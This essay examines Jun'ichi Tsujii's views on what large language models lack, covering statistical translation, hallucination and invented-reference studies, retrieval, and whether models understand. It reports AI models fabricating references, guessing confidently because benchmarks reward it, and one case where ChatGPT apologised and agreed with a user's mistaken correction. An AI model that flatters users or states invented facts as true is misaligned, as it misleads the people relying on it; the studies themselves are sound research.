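# Jun'ichi Tsujii on the limits of large language models

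## Tsujii's earlier judgement of statistical language processing

Jun'ichi Tsujii is a Japanese computational linguist who has spent about fifty years building programs that analyse, translate and search text. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, he has written regularly about what large language models (LLMs) lack. These are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. In his view, they lack a check on truth, understanding, a link to the physical world, and reasoning that yields new knowledge. In 2023 he denied that the models understand, but in 2025 he wrote that they show understanding. He first raised some of these doubts before ChatGPT, about statistical methods that he had used successfully himself.

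Tsujii entered the master's course at Kyoto University in 1971, where Makoto Nagao, then an associate professor, drew him into language processing. Tsujii (2021) recalled this in a talk, *長尾先生の言語観と例からの機械翻訳* ("Nagao's view of language and machine translation from examples"). He wrote his doctorate on question answering, then worked on machine translation in Nagao's MU project from 1982 to 1986. Several commercial Japanese systems adopted the project's model. At the University of Tokyo his group built Enju, an efficient parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence). With colleagues in Manchester he turned to biomedical text mining, the extraction of statements about genes, proteins and similar subjects from published papers. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) set up an AI research centre in 2015, and he was still directing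 it when he described its work in a yearbook essay, *Human-in-the-LoopのAI技術を目指して* ("Towards human-in-the-loop AI"). The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, gave him its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2021.

### How a statistical translator picks a sentence

When Tsujii started out, researchers mostly took the rationalist approach, building language systems from explicit theories and rules. The empiricist approach is to learn such systems from data. From the 1990s until neural networks took over, its dominant form was statistical language processing, in which a program chooses an analysis or a translation using probabilities estimated from text collections.

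A simple statistical translator scores each candidate English sentence on how well its words correspond to the Japanese ones and how probable the English word sequence is. It multiplies the two scores and picks the candidate with the highest product. For example, *hito wa ringo o taberu* means "people eat apples". Its word order is "people, apples, eat", and the particles *wa* and *o* here mark who eats and what gets eaten. The program estimates word correspondences from existing translations. In this example, with illustrative numbers throughout, *hito* corresponds to "people" at 0.5, *ringo* to "apples" at 0.9, and *taberu* to "eat" at 0.8 but to "consume" at only 0.1. If a sentence opens with "people" one time in 100, "eat" follows "people" one time in 50 and "apples" follows "eat" one time in 100, the English sequence has a probability of 2 in a million.

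| Candidate | Word correspondence | Word order (per billion) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| People eat apples | 0.36 | 2,000 | 720 |
| People consume apples | 0.045 | 40 | 1.8 |
| Apples eat people | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |

The language model supplies the word-order score. It requires no translations, only a lot of English text, and assigns any string of words a probability based on how such strings occur in that text. In the table, the program relies almost entirely on this score to tell who eats whom, because the first and last candidates contain the same words. If a fairy tale says *ringo wa hito o taberu*, "apples eat people", the word pairs are the same, so this simple program will again print "People eat apples". Real systems had further terms for reordering, but the method still favoured the usual sentence.

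Neural translation systems later replaced such tables of probabilities. The transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, used a weighting mechanism called attention to let each word's representation draw directly on other words in the text, however distant. From 2018 OpenAI used the output half of that design alone as a language model, GPT. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2024) traces this line of development from translation to ChatGPT.

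### Probabilities and the errors they left

Tsujii's fullest account of what statistics did for the field is his award article, *Natural Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* (2021), which appeared a year before ChatGPT and centres on ambiguity. In *Computational Approach to Natural Language Processing*, an abstract from his Tokyo years, he called it one of the miracles of the human mind that people use language with so little effort when it is so much more ambiguous than any programming language. Ambiguity was much harder for programs to handle. For example, the Japanese verb *asobu* means roughly to spend time without doing anything useful, and its English translation can be "play", "have fun" or "hang around", depending on the situation.

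The MU project translated each phrase by combining the translations of its parts. This gave the system a clear design, and Tsujii credits it with helping the team finish working translators in four years. But the right translation of *asobu* depends on words outside the phrase, so the team had to write rules for the surrounding context case by case, and the rules became clumsy. Better grammars did not remove the difficulty. They could rule out impossible readings but left many possible ones, some far more plausible than others, and linguists had no good formal way to state plausibility.

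Probabilities gave programs a way to choose among the structures a grammar allowed. Once projects such as the Penn Treebank had published large collections of sentences with their structure marked by hand, a program could learn which structures people actually use. Tsujii's group combined probabilities with grammar rules in Enju. Its first stage picked the most probable sequence of grammatical labels for the words, using only local context. The second stage discarded sequences that could not form a sentence. The third built the full structure and checked it against the rest of the grammar, going back for the next candidate if the check failed. Tsujii calls the arrival of probabilistic models a major breakthrough, and he does not retract that judgement in the article.

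He objected that the scores hid parsers' errors on the hard links between words. Researchers usually measured a parser by the share of links it got right, and most links are trivial because they join neighbours. To use illustrative numbers again, a parser might be 99% accurate on a sentence's seventeen easy links and 75% accurate on its three hard ones. Its average would be a respectable 95%. But if errors fall independently, it would get the whole sentence right only about 36% of the time, and four-fifths of its errors would be on the three hard links. Getting every easy link right would raise the average to 96% but leave all the errors on the hard links, which are the ones that matter.

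The article discusses two kinds of links that are hard to identify, the attachment of prepositional phrases and the scope of conjunctions. In "the doctor treated the patient with antibiotics", the phrase "with antibiotics" belongs with "treated", but if "diabetes" replaces "antibiotics", the phrase belongs with "patient". In "infected mice and rats", the rats may or may not be infected. Grammar allows both readings in each case, and readers choose between them using what they know about medicine or the experiment. Tsujii therefore concludes that disambiguation has "obvious limits" unless the system takes a deeper understanding into account.

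The arithmetic in Tsujii's argument holds for any parser. His statement that fully correct sentences remain "very rare" is weaker, because the study he cites for that passage dates from 2009, before neural parsers, and whole-sentence accuracy rises quickly once parsers get better at the hard links. His argument that statistics has a ceiling because hard links need knowledge also assumes that a system cannot learn that knowledge from text. A model trained on enough medical prose may learn that doctors treat with antibiotics and that patients have diabetes. After 2022, Tsujii had to face the question of whether this would count as the deeper understanding he had in mind or as a way of doing without it.

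### A large collection of text as a knowledge base

Tsujii had tried at the very start to build a system that got its knowledge from text. In the 1970s, he and Nagao built a question-answering system on top of a large text base. He later wrote that "my naiveté led me to believe initially" that a large collection of text could serve as a knowledge base.

He gives two reasons for dropping the project. The first, which no longer applies, was that he lacked a large text collection, a usable parser, and the necessary storage and processing speed. The second was that answering questions turned out to involve common sense and human ways of reasoning, and people's models of the world differ, so he could not say what the system was supposed to know. He judged the target ill-defined and spent the next decades working on the forms of language.

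Biomedicine brought him back because it removed the second obstacle, at least within that field. Biologists largely agree on what counts as knowledge in their field, and they had already put much of it into databases and ontologies (agreed classifications of things such as genes and anatomical parts). The Tokyo and Manchester teams marked up 2,000 abstracts, the GENIA corpus, with grammatical structure and with the entities and events that specialists cared about, and linked those entities and events to the ontologies. They treated the papers as text to be connected to a knowledge base, not as the knowledge base itself. Claims in different papers often contradicted each other, and authors made them with varying confidence, so the teams also worked on judging from the wording how firmly an author had asserted a claim.

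Tsujii (2012), in *情報検索から情報構造化* ("From information retrieval to information structuring"), described how text holds a great deal of unstructured information that is hard to get out, as when someone spends hours searching the web for a way to repair a broken device. In his account, question-and-answer sites and Wikipedia help because people have already arranged the information around the questions and subjects that others are likely to look up.

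None of this shows that text cannot be a source of knowledge. The 1970s system lacked almost everything it needed, so its failure is weak evidence about a network trained on much of the web. The biomedical work is better evidence because the teams had plenty of text, and the papers disagreed often enough that a program could not treat every claim as fact.

### The 2012 article on rationalism and empiricism

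Tsujii is easy to misquote on the dispute between rules and data. His Japanese article *合理主義と経験主義のはざまで* ("Between rationalism and empiricism") appeared in May 2012 in a special issue of the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2012) on "Post-Empirical Natural Language Processing". The issue's contents page gives the article the English subtitle "Computation Model of Mental Processes". The philosopher Shun Tsugita read out four theses from its opening pages in a conversation printed in the science magazine *Kagaku*, Orita, Kubota and Tsugita (2024), *言語学と機械学習の「共闘」は可能か？* ("Can linguistics and machine learning fight side by side?"). The theses are that empiricist language processing has become too dominant; that it has used up the easy problems on which it gets good results; that the remaining problems require another look at the hard questions rationalists used to ask;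 and that empiricist work that avoids those questions will go on producing trivial improvements.

Tsugita described this as the article's sorting of the issues and named nobody as its originator. Two months earlier in the same magazine, the machine-learning researcher Ichigaku Takigawa had attributed the last two theses to Kenneth Church, an American pioneer of statistical methods, in Takigawa and Orita (2024), *大規模言語モデルは人間の言語能力の解明に役立つのか？* ("Can large language models help explain human language ability?"). Tsujii most likely opened by summarising *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), an essay that Church had submitted some months before. There Church recalled that the empiricists of the 1990s had wanted only "a seat at the table" and had not foreseen how completely they would win. His later summary, in *The Case for Empiricism (With and Without Statistics)* (2014), is milder than the four theses.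 He argued that graduate programmes should make room for both approaches, since whatever is in fashion today will probably not dominate tomorrow. The theses are therefore not evidence of what Tsujii himself believed in 2012, except that he thought them worth starting from.

Takigawa heard Tsujii lecture in 2014, expecting a defence of machine learning, and was surprised to hear him say that Noam Chomsky, the leading rationalist in linguistics, had the wrong method but the right programme. The remark is second-hand and ten years old, but it agrees with Tsujii's 2021 article, which ends by calling for engineers and linguists to reconnect.

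Takigawa thinks the main problems Tsujii discussed in his 2012 article, such as the dependence of meaning on context and links between distant words, may be on their way to a technical solution. He considers two others untouched: how children learn so much from so little evidence, and how symbols relate to what people have in mind. Tsugita said more bluntly that the swing back to rationalism never came and may not have been needed. The third thesis has done badly as a forecast about performance, because systems learned to handle context without anyone first settling the rationalists' questions, but it still stands as a claim about explaining human language. Takigawa says that machine learning by itself is meant for prediction, not explanation.

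### The 2021 verdict on neural models

By the time of the award article, Tsujii's collaborators were using neural language models. Their system for extracting events from biomedical papers ran on BioBERT, a small model by present standards, and they had stopped representing grammar explicitly because they assumed the model already contained it. Tsujii approvingly called the change a paradigm shift. Image, speech and knowledge processing had each used different techniques, but now they all used neural networks, which made combining language with pictures, sounds or databases far more feasible than he and his colleagues used to think. He expected this to help with the field's hardest problems. He did not expect text alone to be enough, and gave the example of similarities between proteins that people's writing about them barely reflects.

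Tsujii worried that work on large language models was drifting away from the other disciplines that study language. He was also concerned that the networks were black boxes, which made it difficult to analyse why a system failed. He feared that the field might meet difficulties like those of first-generation machine translation.

The machine translation systems of the 1950s and 1960s replaced source expressions with target ones in no principled order. Their builders could raise overall quality by adjusting the program, but they had no theory of what was going wrong. As a result, the adjustments piled up without solving the real difficulties, and nobody could tell how far the method would go. After the sceptical American ALPAC report of 1966, most universities gave up on machine translation, and the surviving commercial systems had grown too convoluted to change. Tsujii saw the same risk in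 adjusting neural models to raise a score, though he granted that the two technologies have very different characteristics.

First-generation systems stopped improving, but neural models kept improving as developers enlarged them, and this difference has mattered more than the similarity between them. According to NII, GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of human candidates on an American bar examination within two years of the article. Takigawa also objects on principle that machine learning became much more accurate precisely by giving up on models that people can interpret. If he is right, the progress required opaque models, and the analysis Tsujii asked for might have slowed it down.

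But Tsujii also predicted that without such analysis "erratic and unexpected behaviors" would remain and limit what the systems could be used for. That prediction has held up better. In the conversation in *Kagaku*, recorded in December 2023, Tsugita listed models that did well on standard tests but lost accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms, and others that answered a reading question correctly after seeing only the answer options. As with the parsing scores, the results were good on average despite an underlying problem. The linguist Yusuke Kubota replied that a student who has mastered exam technique might also be able to choose the right answer from the options alone, and Tsugita agreed that the criticism can also apply to people.

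## Natural text is not the same as true text

Tsujii (2023), in *ChatGPT革命* ("The ChatGPT revolution"), attributed ChatGPT's false statements to a confusion between two views of an LLM. Training makes it a model of natural text, but many people consult it for facts, using it as what he called a store of knowledge.

Tsujii uses "naturalness" to mean how well a text fits the patterns of real language, including patterns of meaning, such as people eating apples and not the reverse. "X is the president of Y" is natural because it describes a person heading an organisation, so producing it is not an error for a language model, even if X does not run Y. A model can learn this pattern as well from a web page that names the wrong president as from one that names the right one. Developers can therefore train on text of doubtful truth and still get a good model of language. But the model is not a store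 of knowledge, and people who use it as one will encounter hallucinations, which are fluent statements that present something false or invented as fact.

Tsujii wrote that ChatGPT, when asked about someone's career, may name the wrong employer, add achievements that are not theirs, or describe a person who does not exist. In his more worrying medical example, "Drug X is effective against disease Z" is a natural sentence whether or not the drug works, and most readers cannot easily tell whether it is true. He warned that even natural output does not rest on knowledge that experts have stated or checked.

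This shows that a model of natural text is not guaranteed to produce true text, but the model may still contain facts. Tsujii's own example of a language model suggests that it does. After "the capital of the UK is", "London" is more probable than "Paris" or "Tokyo". The natural continuation is also the true one, because so many texts contain it. Tsujii granted that the difference is subtle and that users can often treat the output as retrieved knowledge, but he did not work out when they can.

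### Why rare facts go wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model would make errors even if every training text were true, so their argument does not need Tsujii's premise about false texts. Their proof compares writing with a yes-or-no test. The test contains equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above some threshold. The model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate on the test. Models do well on spelling because it has patterns they can learn, but they cannot work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in language.

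For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that give a fact found nowhere else in the data:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose there are 364 wrong dates for each birthday, a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero. The model will then get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. It is unlikely to get Einstein's wrong, since many texts repeat it. In Tsujii's terms, naturalness is a good guide to truth when a fact is often repeated, but not when it appears only once.

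The two accounts differ over what happens next. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had just the initial training on text. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Finished models go on guessing, they argue, because the usual tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a model that is only 10% sure does better by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. To make a model answer only when it is more than 90% sure, the penalty would be nine points, and guessing at 60% confidence would then lose three points on average. Developers could make that change without adding a store of knowledge.

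Jun'ichiro Niimi (2025), in *大規模言語モデルの構造的問題としてのハルシネーションの不可避性についての一考察* ("On the inevitability of hallucination as a structural problem of large language models"), is closer to Tsujii and more pessimistic. A model can learn the general pattern "A is B" only from many sentences with particular As and Bs, so it picks up facts as a by-product that nobody can separate from the grammar. He also gave several models 3,269 yes-or-no questions. Telling them to act as an expert university professor raised accuracy by about four percentage points on average, which is odd behaviour for a store of knowledge. The gain for GPT-4.1-mini was much smaller, from 74.8% to 76.0%, and Niimi could not rule out that the role had improved the models' reasoning. ​

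Niimi's conclusion that hallucination is unavoidable merits a narrower wording, since it holds only for a model that must always answer.

### Invented references

References are a good test of this explanation, because most scholarly works appear in few texts and anyone can check whether a work exists. Tsujii returned to the subject in his 2024 essay, *人間中心の人工知能―再考* ("Human-centred AI reconsidered"), and cited a 2023 paper by Walters and Wilder, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge, with at least five scholarly sources. They then searched for all 636 references. Of GPT-3.5's 222 references, 55% did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's 414. Of the references that did exist, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of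 GPT-4's contained a substantive error, such as a wrong year. The invented references were natural in Tsujii's sense, since every reference was at least broadly relevant and 98% of the invented articles had the name of a real journal.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a much larger check of 69,557 references generated without search by ten commercial models, mostly small or cheap ones. The share that his software could not match to a real work ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than the older Haiku 3.5. The true rates of invented references are probably a little lower, because a second check of 75 supposedly invented references found that 8 were real.

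His results fit the rare-facts explanation. Every model invented more references when he asked for recent works than when he asked for foundational ones, and the real works they named were mostly well known, with a median of 359 to 1,133 citations depending on the model. Linardon and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in psychiatry in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. According to Naser's summary, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

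### Separating the store from the language model

Tsujii's remedy in 2023 was to use the LLM for natural wording and take the facts from a separate source. His team did this in e-VITA, a European-Japanese project to build a conversational health coach for older people. All the health information came from guidelines by bodies such as the World Health Organization, the US National Institutes of Health and Harvard Medical School. ChatGPT only phrased the replies and simplified long explanations. Tsujii reported good results but gave no figures.

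This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a model checked documents to draw on when it is asked a question. He expected other developers to retrieve from company documents or ordinary web search. He adds in a footnote that web search does not solve the problem of misinformation, although filtering out unreliable sites and showing the source of each answer would help.

Search helps most when the model's memory cannot contain the answer. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 89–97% of multiple-choice news questions correctly with search and 51–61% without it, while random guessing would score 20%. But in *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of information-seeking questions, search did not meaningfully change the factual accuracy of GPT-5.4 or Claude 4.6, probably because the models already knew most of what the questions required.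 *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests search with little-known subjects and questions that chain several facts together, because models are less likely to hold those answers in memory.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed questions on law, research, medicine and programming to be hard even for models with search. They followed up twice on each question and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, an automatic checker opened each cited source and failed the claim if the source was wrong or did not support it. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

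| | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all four subjects | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| Research questions: wrong or missing source | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Research questions: source does not support the claim | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |

A true claim with the wrong citation also fails, so these are not rates of falsehood. The last row still weakens the case for Tsujii's division of labour. With search, the models could largely find real sources, but they still attributed claims to them that the sources did not contain. One answer correctly cited the paper behind a factual quiz but described its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that do not change. This was partly because the models often could not open PDF files. But a model that only phrases other people's facts can still alter them,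 so a health coach built like e-VITA would need a check on the phrasing too.

Supplying the documents directly seems to reduce this risk. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2025), in *JHARS*, a Japanese benchmark for RAG, found low hallucination rates in three models, including GPT-4o, though some of the errors were serious. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, describe a system with a small, trusted document store that hallucinated much less but also declined to answer more often. Their own test used the ordinary ChatGPT-5, with web search available but not required. Of the 2,736 references it gave on orthopaedic questions, 7.13% were invented, and only 49.34% were correct in every detail.

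The education researcher Daisuke Fujikawa (2025), in *ハルシネーションと記号接地問題* ("Hallucination and the symbol grounding problem"), judged that by December 2024 the hallucinations reported earlier were basically solved for text. That is close to right for well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search scores 95.1% on one set of short factual questions. But it is wrong for specialised questions that require sources, at least for the models tested so far. GPT-5.2 did clearly better than GPT-5 in Fan and colleagues' test, so models released since have probably improved on the rates in the table.

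### Passive intelligence

In 2024 Tsujii went further and called general-purpose AI a passive intelligence, one that takes in its training text without examining whether it is true or ethically right. He inferred this from the fact that developers clean the training text, train the model to match human preferences, and supply checked documents through RAG. He reasoned that none of this would be necessary if the AI could examine truth and ethics itself. His 2025 essay, *言語処理から見たマルチモーダルAI* ("Multimodal AI from the perspective of language processing"), does not return to hallucination.

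The inference works for base models, which reproduce errors from their training text, but it is weaker for finished models. Training on human preferences changes the network itself, so any judgement it instils becomes part of the model. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But it can also reward confident invention, because human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). RAG supports Tsujii's conclusion least of all, because a model that needs to look up a fact may still be able to judge it, just as a doctor who looks up a dose may still be able to judge whether it is safe.

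A better, more direct test is whether models can detect when they are likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kadotani, Nishida and colleagues (2024) reported a less encouraging result from an early Japanese test in *大規模言語モデルは自身のHallucinationを検知できるか？* ("Can large language models detect their own hallucinations?"). GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 58.2% of its own hallucinations.

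Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 questions about news that was probably too recent for their training data and 200 on common knowledge. Without search, the models declined to answer 43–77% of the news questions and at most 0.5% of the others. They were partly reacting to wording, since 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". The models also did not reliably search when they judged that they could not answer. Mistral Small was right on 38 of the 39 news questions for which it searched, but it did not search on 152 others and declined to answer 90 of those.

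Fan and colleagues found a gap in this self-knowledge. Models tended to decline questions about made-up artworks and papers, but guessed about real, obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure work leaves enough trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile. If so, the warning signal is weakest for the rare facts that models most often get wrong.

The checker in the same study is the strongest evidence against passivity, at least for whole systems. It combined GPT-5-mini with web search and read the cited sources. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with the human verdict 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Two human annotators agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time on the same questions. A system built from a small LLM can therefore check whether a document supports a claim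 nearly as well as a postgraduate student. But it still depends on the documents it finds, so Tsujii's caveat about web search also applies to the checker. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that search improved models' detection and correction of hallucinations, but that the quality of the search results limited the gain.

Ethics is harder to test because people disagree about the standard. Tsujii pointed out that developers have to train their human raters to apply the same values, and he thought it unacceptable for one organisation to choose those values for everyone. His objection would remain even if a model applied the chosen values perfectly.

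### Human bias as the counterweight

In 2024, Tsujii rejected both the idea that AI judges more rationally because it has taken in more text and the idea that people are uniformly wise and truthful. He did not conclude that people should simply supervise the machine. People decide using a small part of the information available to them, look for evidence that suits them, and cling to the first number they hear. Filtering software and like-minded online groups already make this worse.

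He wanted human and artificial intelligence to make up for each other's faults. He argued that this requires people to be able to follow an AI system's reasoning and control what it does. Earlier statistical analysis of large datasets had helped correct human bias because analysts could understand the method and accept the result, whereas deep learning produces judgements that are hard to trace. He also criticised the EU's AI Act for concentrating on the risks of AI, when AI might reduce the risks of poor human judgement.

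The plan works only to the extent that the faults differ, and training on human ratings passes some human faults on to the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Tsujii himself warned that AI could amplify people's biases through misuse or error. Ehara, another contributor to the 2025 yearbook, asked ChatGPT whether the "right-hand" side hall of a shrine is on the right or the left as one faces the main building. It answered that the hall is generally on the right. When he asked whether it was not in fact on the left, ChatGPT apologised and agreed. A visitor who already believed either answer could have taken ChatGPT's reply as confirmation.

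## Do the models understand? Tsujii's answers from 2023 to 2025

When Tsujii called AI a passive intelligence in 2024, he meant that it does not question what it reads. Whether it understands what it reads is a separate matter. Situational understanding means applying general knowledge to the situation a text describes, while critical understanding means examining whether the text is true and judging its worth. A patient who understands a leaflet's instructions on who should take a drug and when, but does not ask whether the drug works, has only situational understanding. Tsujii uses one Japanese word, *rikai*, for both kinds, which makes his answers from 2023 to 2025 look more contradictory than they are, although they do conflict.

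### Three answers in three years

In 2023 Tsujii said that the models do not understand. He granted that ChatGPT appears to understand its instructions and the text it works on, but he attributed this to training on large amounts of data. He took hallucination as a sign that a model trained on human text cannot examine truth, judge value or understand. He added that it cannot analyse a subject for itself and create new knowledge from its own judgement. He said that people understand something and then put the result into words, which are a shadow of their understanding, and that the model only manipulates the shadows.

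He therefore dismissed as hype the popular claims that ChatGPT was a first step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's), superhuman intelligence, and the singularity, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours. Tsujii thought the technology's harms came from the people using it as a tool, and that such talk was a way to avoid facing those harms.

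Part of this argument is weak, since an ability that comes from training is still an ability. The same essay contains some evidence against it. Tsujii reported that a model shown the worked solution to one arithmetic problem could apply the steps to a similar one. A pupil who did this would normally get some credit for understanding the method. He added that the ability seemed to appear only in models with more than a hundred billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and he called the reason an unsolved puzzle.

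In 2024 Tsujii still denied that the models understand. He wrote that a summary by ChatGPT, though useful, differs in essence from one by an expert who understands the content. Specialists often found mistakes in its summaries of scientific papers, so he wanted people to check any summary that mattered. By then he was calling ChatGPT an AGI himself, meaning only that developers had not built it for one particular task. He linked the idea of the singularity to overrating AI. In his view, people who believe a machine judges better because it has processed more text will rank it above human beings and may go on to expect a superintelligence.

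In 2025 Tsujii wrote that LLMs had turned out to show an ability to understand, and that translation had come with it as a "by-product". He described the ability as holding a vast amount of knowledge about situations in a fairly abstract form and applying it to the particular situation in a text. He considered this ability fundamental to human intelligence and extremely hard to build, and he attributed the success of LLMs to it. He left open how far it supports their more specialised skills, such as programming and mathematics, and whether training in those skills strengthens it.

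Other Japanese researchers also thought AI had changed. Sadao Kurohashi, who works on language processing, said in a spring 2025 interview that AI had only recently begun to have "real cleverness", meaning the kind that supports people's intellectual work rather than a supercomputer's speed. Naoaki Okazaki, who had supplied a figure for Tsujii's 2023 essay, gave a lecture in July 2026 on how AI "thinks" and speaks. He introduced it by saying that AI now writes programs in place of people and solves difficult mathematical problems.

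Tsujii's 2023 remark about hype has held up poorly on general ability, and he comes close to conceding this in his 2025 essay. He does not mention superintelligence or the singularity there, so he did not withdraw that part of the remark.

### Why understanding mattered to a translator

For decades, Tsujii had wanted translation systems to use understanding. In the 1980s, many researchers hoped to translate by converting a sentence into an abstract representation of its content and then generating the other language from it. Tsujii objected in 1986, and still maintained in 2021, that this wrongly assumes a sentence and its translation carry the same information. The abstract representation kept the proposition but tended to lose the speaker's emphasis and sympathies and the distinction between old and new information. A translator also has to add information. Japanese has no articles, for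 example, so someone translating into English must choose between "a lamp" and "the lamp".

A program that understood the text could supply what was missing, but according to Tsujii, translation based on understanding was "a kind of taboo" among machine translation researchers. Some had proposed it during an earlier AI boom, but the field judged it technically impossible and forgot about it. Even the researchers whose work on neural translation led to the transformer kept to the principle of translating a sentence without understanding it.

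Tsujii had once looked for a way around the problem. In *Machine Translation without a source text* (1990), Somers, Tsujii and Jones proposed getting the missing information from the writer, who knows what the message is supposed to achieve. Their system would act as an "intelligent secretary with knowledge of the foreign language". The writer, who would not need to know that language, would provide a rough sketch, and the system would ask questions until it had enough information to compose the foreign text.

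The design stored each source expression with a target expression and the point in a conversation at which the two are equivalent. The English reply "OK" could become *wakarimashita* when someone has been explaining something, *ii desu yo* when the speaker is agreeing, or *ijoo desu* when the discussion is over and the subject is about to change. If the system could not tell which was meant, it would prompt for clarification. In a related project for British Telecom, users chose from English menus, and the system assembled business letters in French, German and Spanish from fragments that a translator had prepared.

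This worked only for narrow subjects. Somers and colleagues chose conference registration and hotel booking, where they could map out in advance what people were likely to say. They considered a system that would simply question writers about their intentions and goals, but did not see what it could ask without a fixed subject. When a user typed something unexpected, the system could either steer them back towards what it was prepared for or switch temporarily to ordinary machine translation, without a guarantee of quality.

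In Tsujii's view, LLMs have made translation without a source text a reality. His example is an email to an overseas acquaintance. The model's corrected version was so polished that it sounded distant, and its more casual version was too familiar for a professor, so he combined the two. This was still much faster than writing the email alone. The model is not quite the secretary of 1990, because Tsujii had to notice for himself that the tone did not suit the relationship. The bigger change is that he did not have to choose the subject from a list, a restriction that had held back the earlier design. The general knowledge that he now calls understanding removed it.

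### The translation trials

Tsujii tested this understanding by asking an LLM, which he does not name, to translate a few sentences. He started with the Japanese for "Please turn off the lamp on the table". The Japanese word *ue* covers both "on" and "above", and the sentence does not show whether the lamp touches the table. The model used "on". Tsujii then added a sentence before the request saying that the lamp was hanging from the ceiling, and the model changed "on" to "above". When he asked why, it explained the general difference between the two words and added that a lamp hanging from the ceiling is above the table. He concluded that it had applied a general rule to the specific situation.

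His next example was *yamenasai*, roughly "stop it". In one situation a mother says it to a small child teasing a puppy, and in the other a teacher says it to pupils chatting in class. The model offered different translations for each. Some included words such as "dog", "talking" and "lesson", which came from the description of the situation rather than the Japanese phrase. The model also commented on how the options differed in urgency and implied relationship.

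The pronoun trial was harder. Japanese has several translations of "they", and the choice can depend on whether the people are men or women. Tsujii wrote a deliberately confusing English passage about men who break into a house and the women inside it, with two alternative endings. In one, "they" take the money and leave, and in the other, "they" call the police. The grammar doesn't settle who "they" are, so a human reader considers who would be likely to take the money or call the police. The model's translations matched the usual human reading in both cases.

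The model also said that the English was poor. Tsujii gave it the passage without the last sentence and asked who had been killed, and it answered that probably everyone in both groups had been. He agreed that the passage read like a badly written puzzle and asked for a clearer version. The model replaced the repeated "they" with "the women" or "the intruders", correctly each time, although the word "intruders" was not in the original. For Tsujii, this showed that the system had connected the situation with the word's meaning, and that LLMs have built a fairly good internal version of the space of concepts that human language forms.

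### Understanding or association?

His argument has four premises:

- The right translation sometimes depends on facts that the sentence leaves out.
- A translator can only supply those facts by applying general knowledge to the situation.
- Applying general knowledge in this way is a form of understanding.
- The LLM chose the right translation in cases of this kind.

If all four are true, the LLM understands, at least in the situational sense. The lamp sentence shows that translation can depend on missing facts, but applying general knowledge may not be the only way to supply them. English texts about lamps, ceilings and tables probably use "above" often, so a model could choose it based on which words usually appear together. Tsujii called this naturalness in 2023. Similarly, "intruders" is a common word in stories about break-ins, and "dog" and "talking" could come almost directly from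 the prompt.

The trials had some control, since Tsujii changed one sentence and left the rest alone. The translation changed in the right direction, which rules out a model that ignores the situation. But the right answer was also the usual one every time, so a model that follows the usual associations could also have produced these results. The simple statistical translator had the same problem, because it would print "People eat apples" even when in the fairy tale apples ate people. A stronger test would use situations in which the usual answer is wrong. The examples in this table are illustrations, not trials that Tsujii reports.

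| Phrase to translate | Unusual situation | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp *ue* the table | The lamp used to hang from the ceiling but has fallen and is lying on the table, still lit | "on" |
| *Yamenasai* | A teacher speaks to a silent pupil who is teasing a puppy during a lesson | Something about the dog, not about talking |
| They called the police | The men are neighbours who break in after hearing a noise and catch the women burgling the house | The men |

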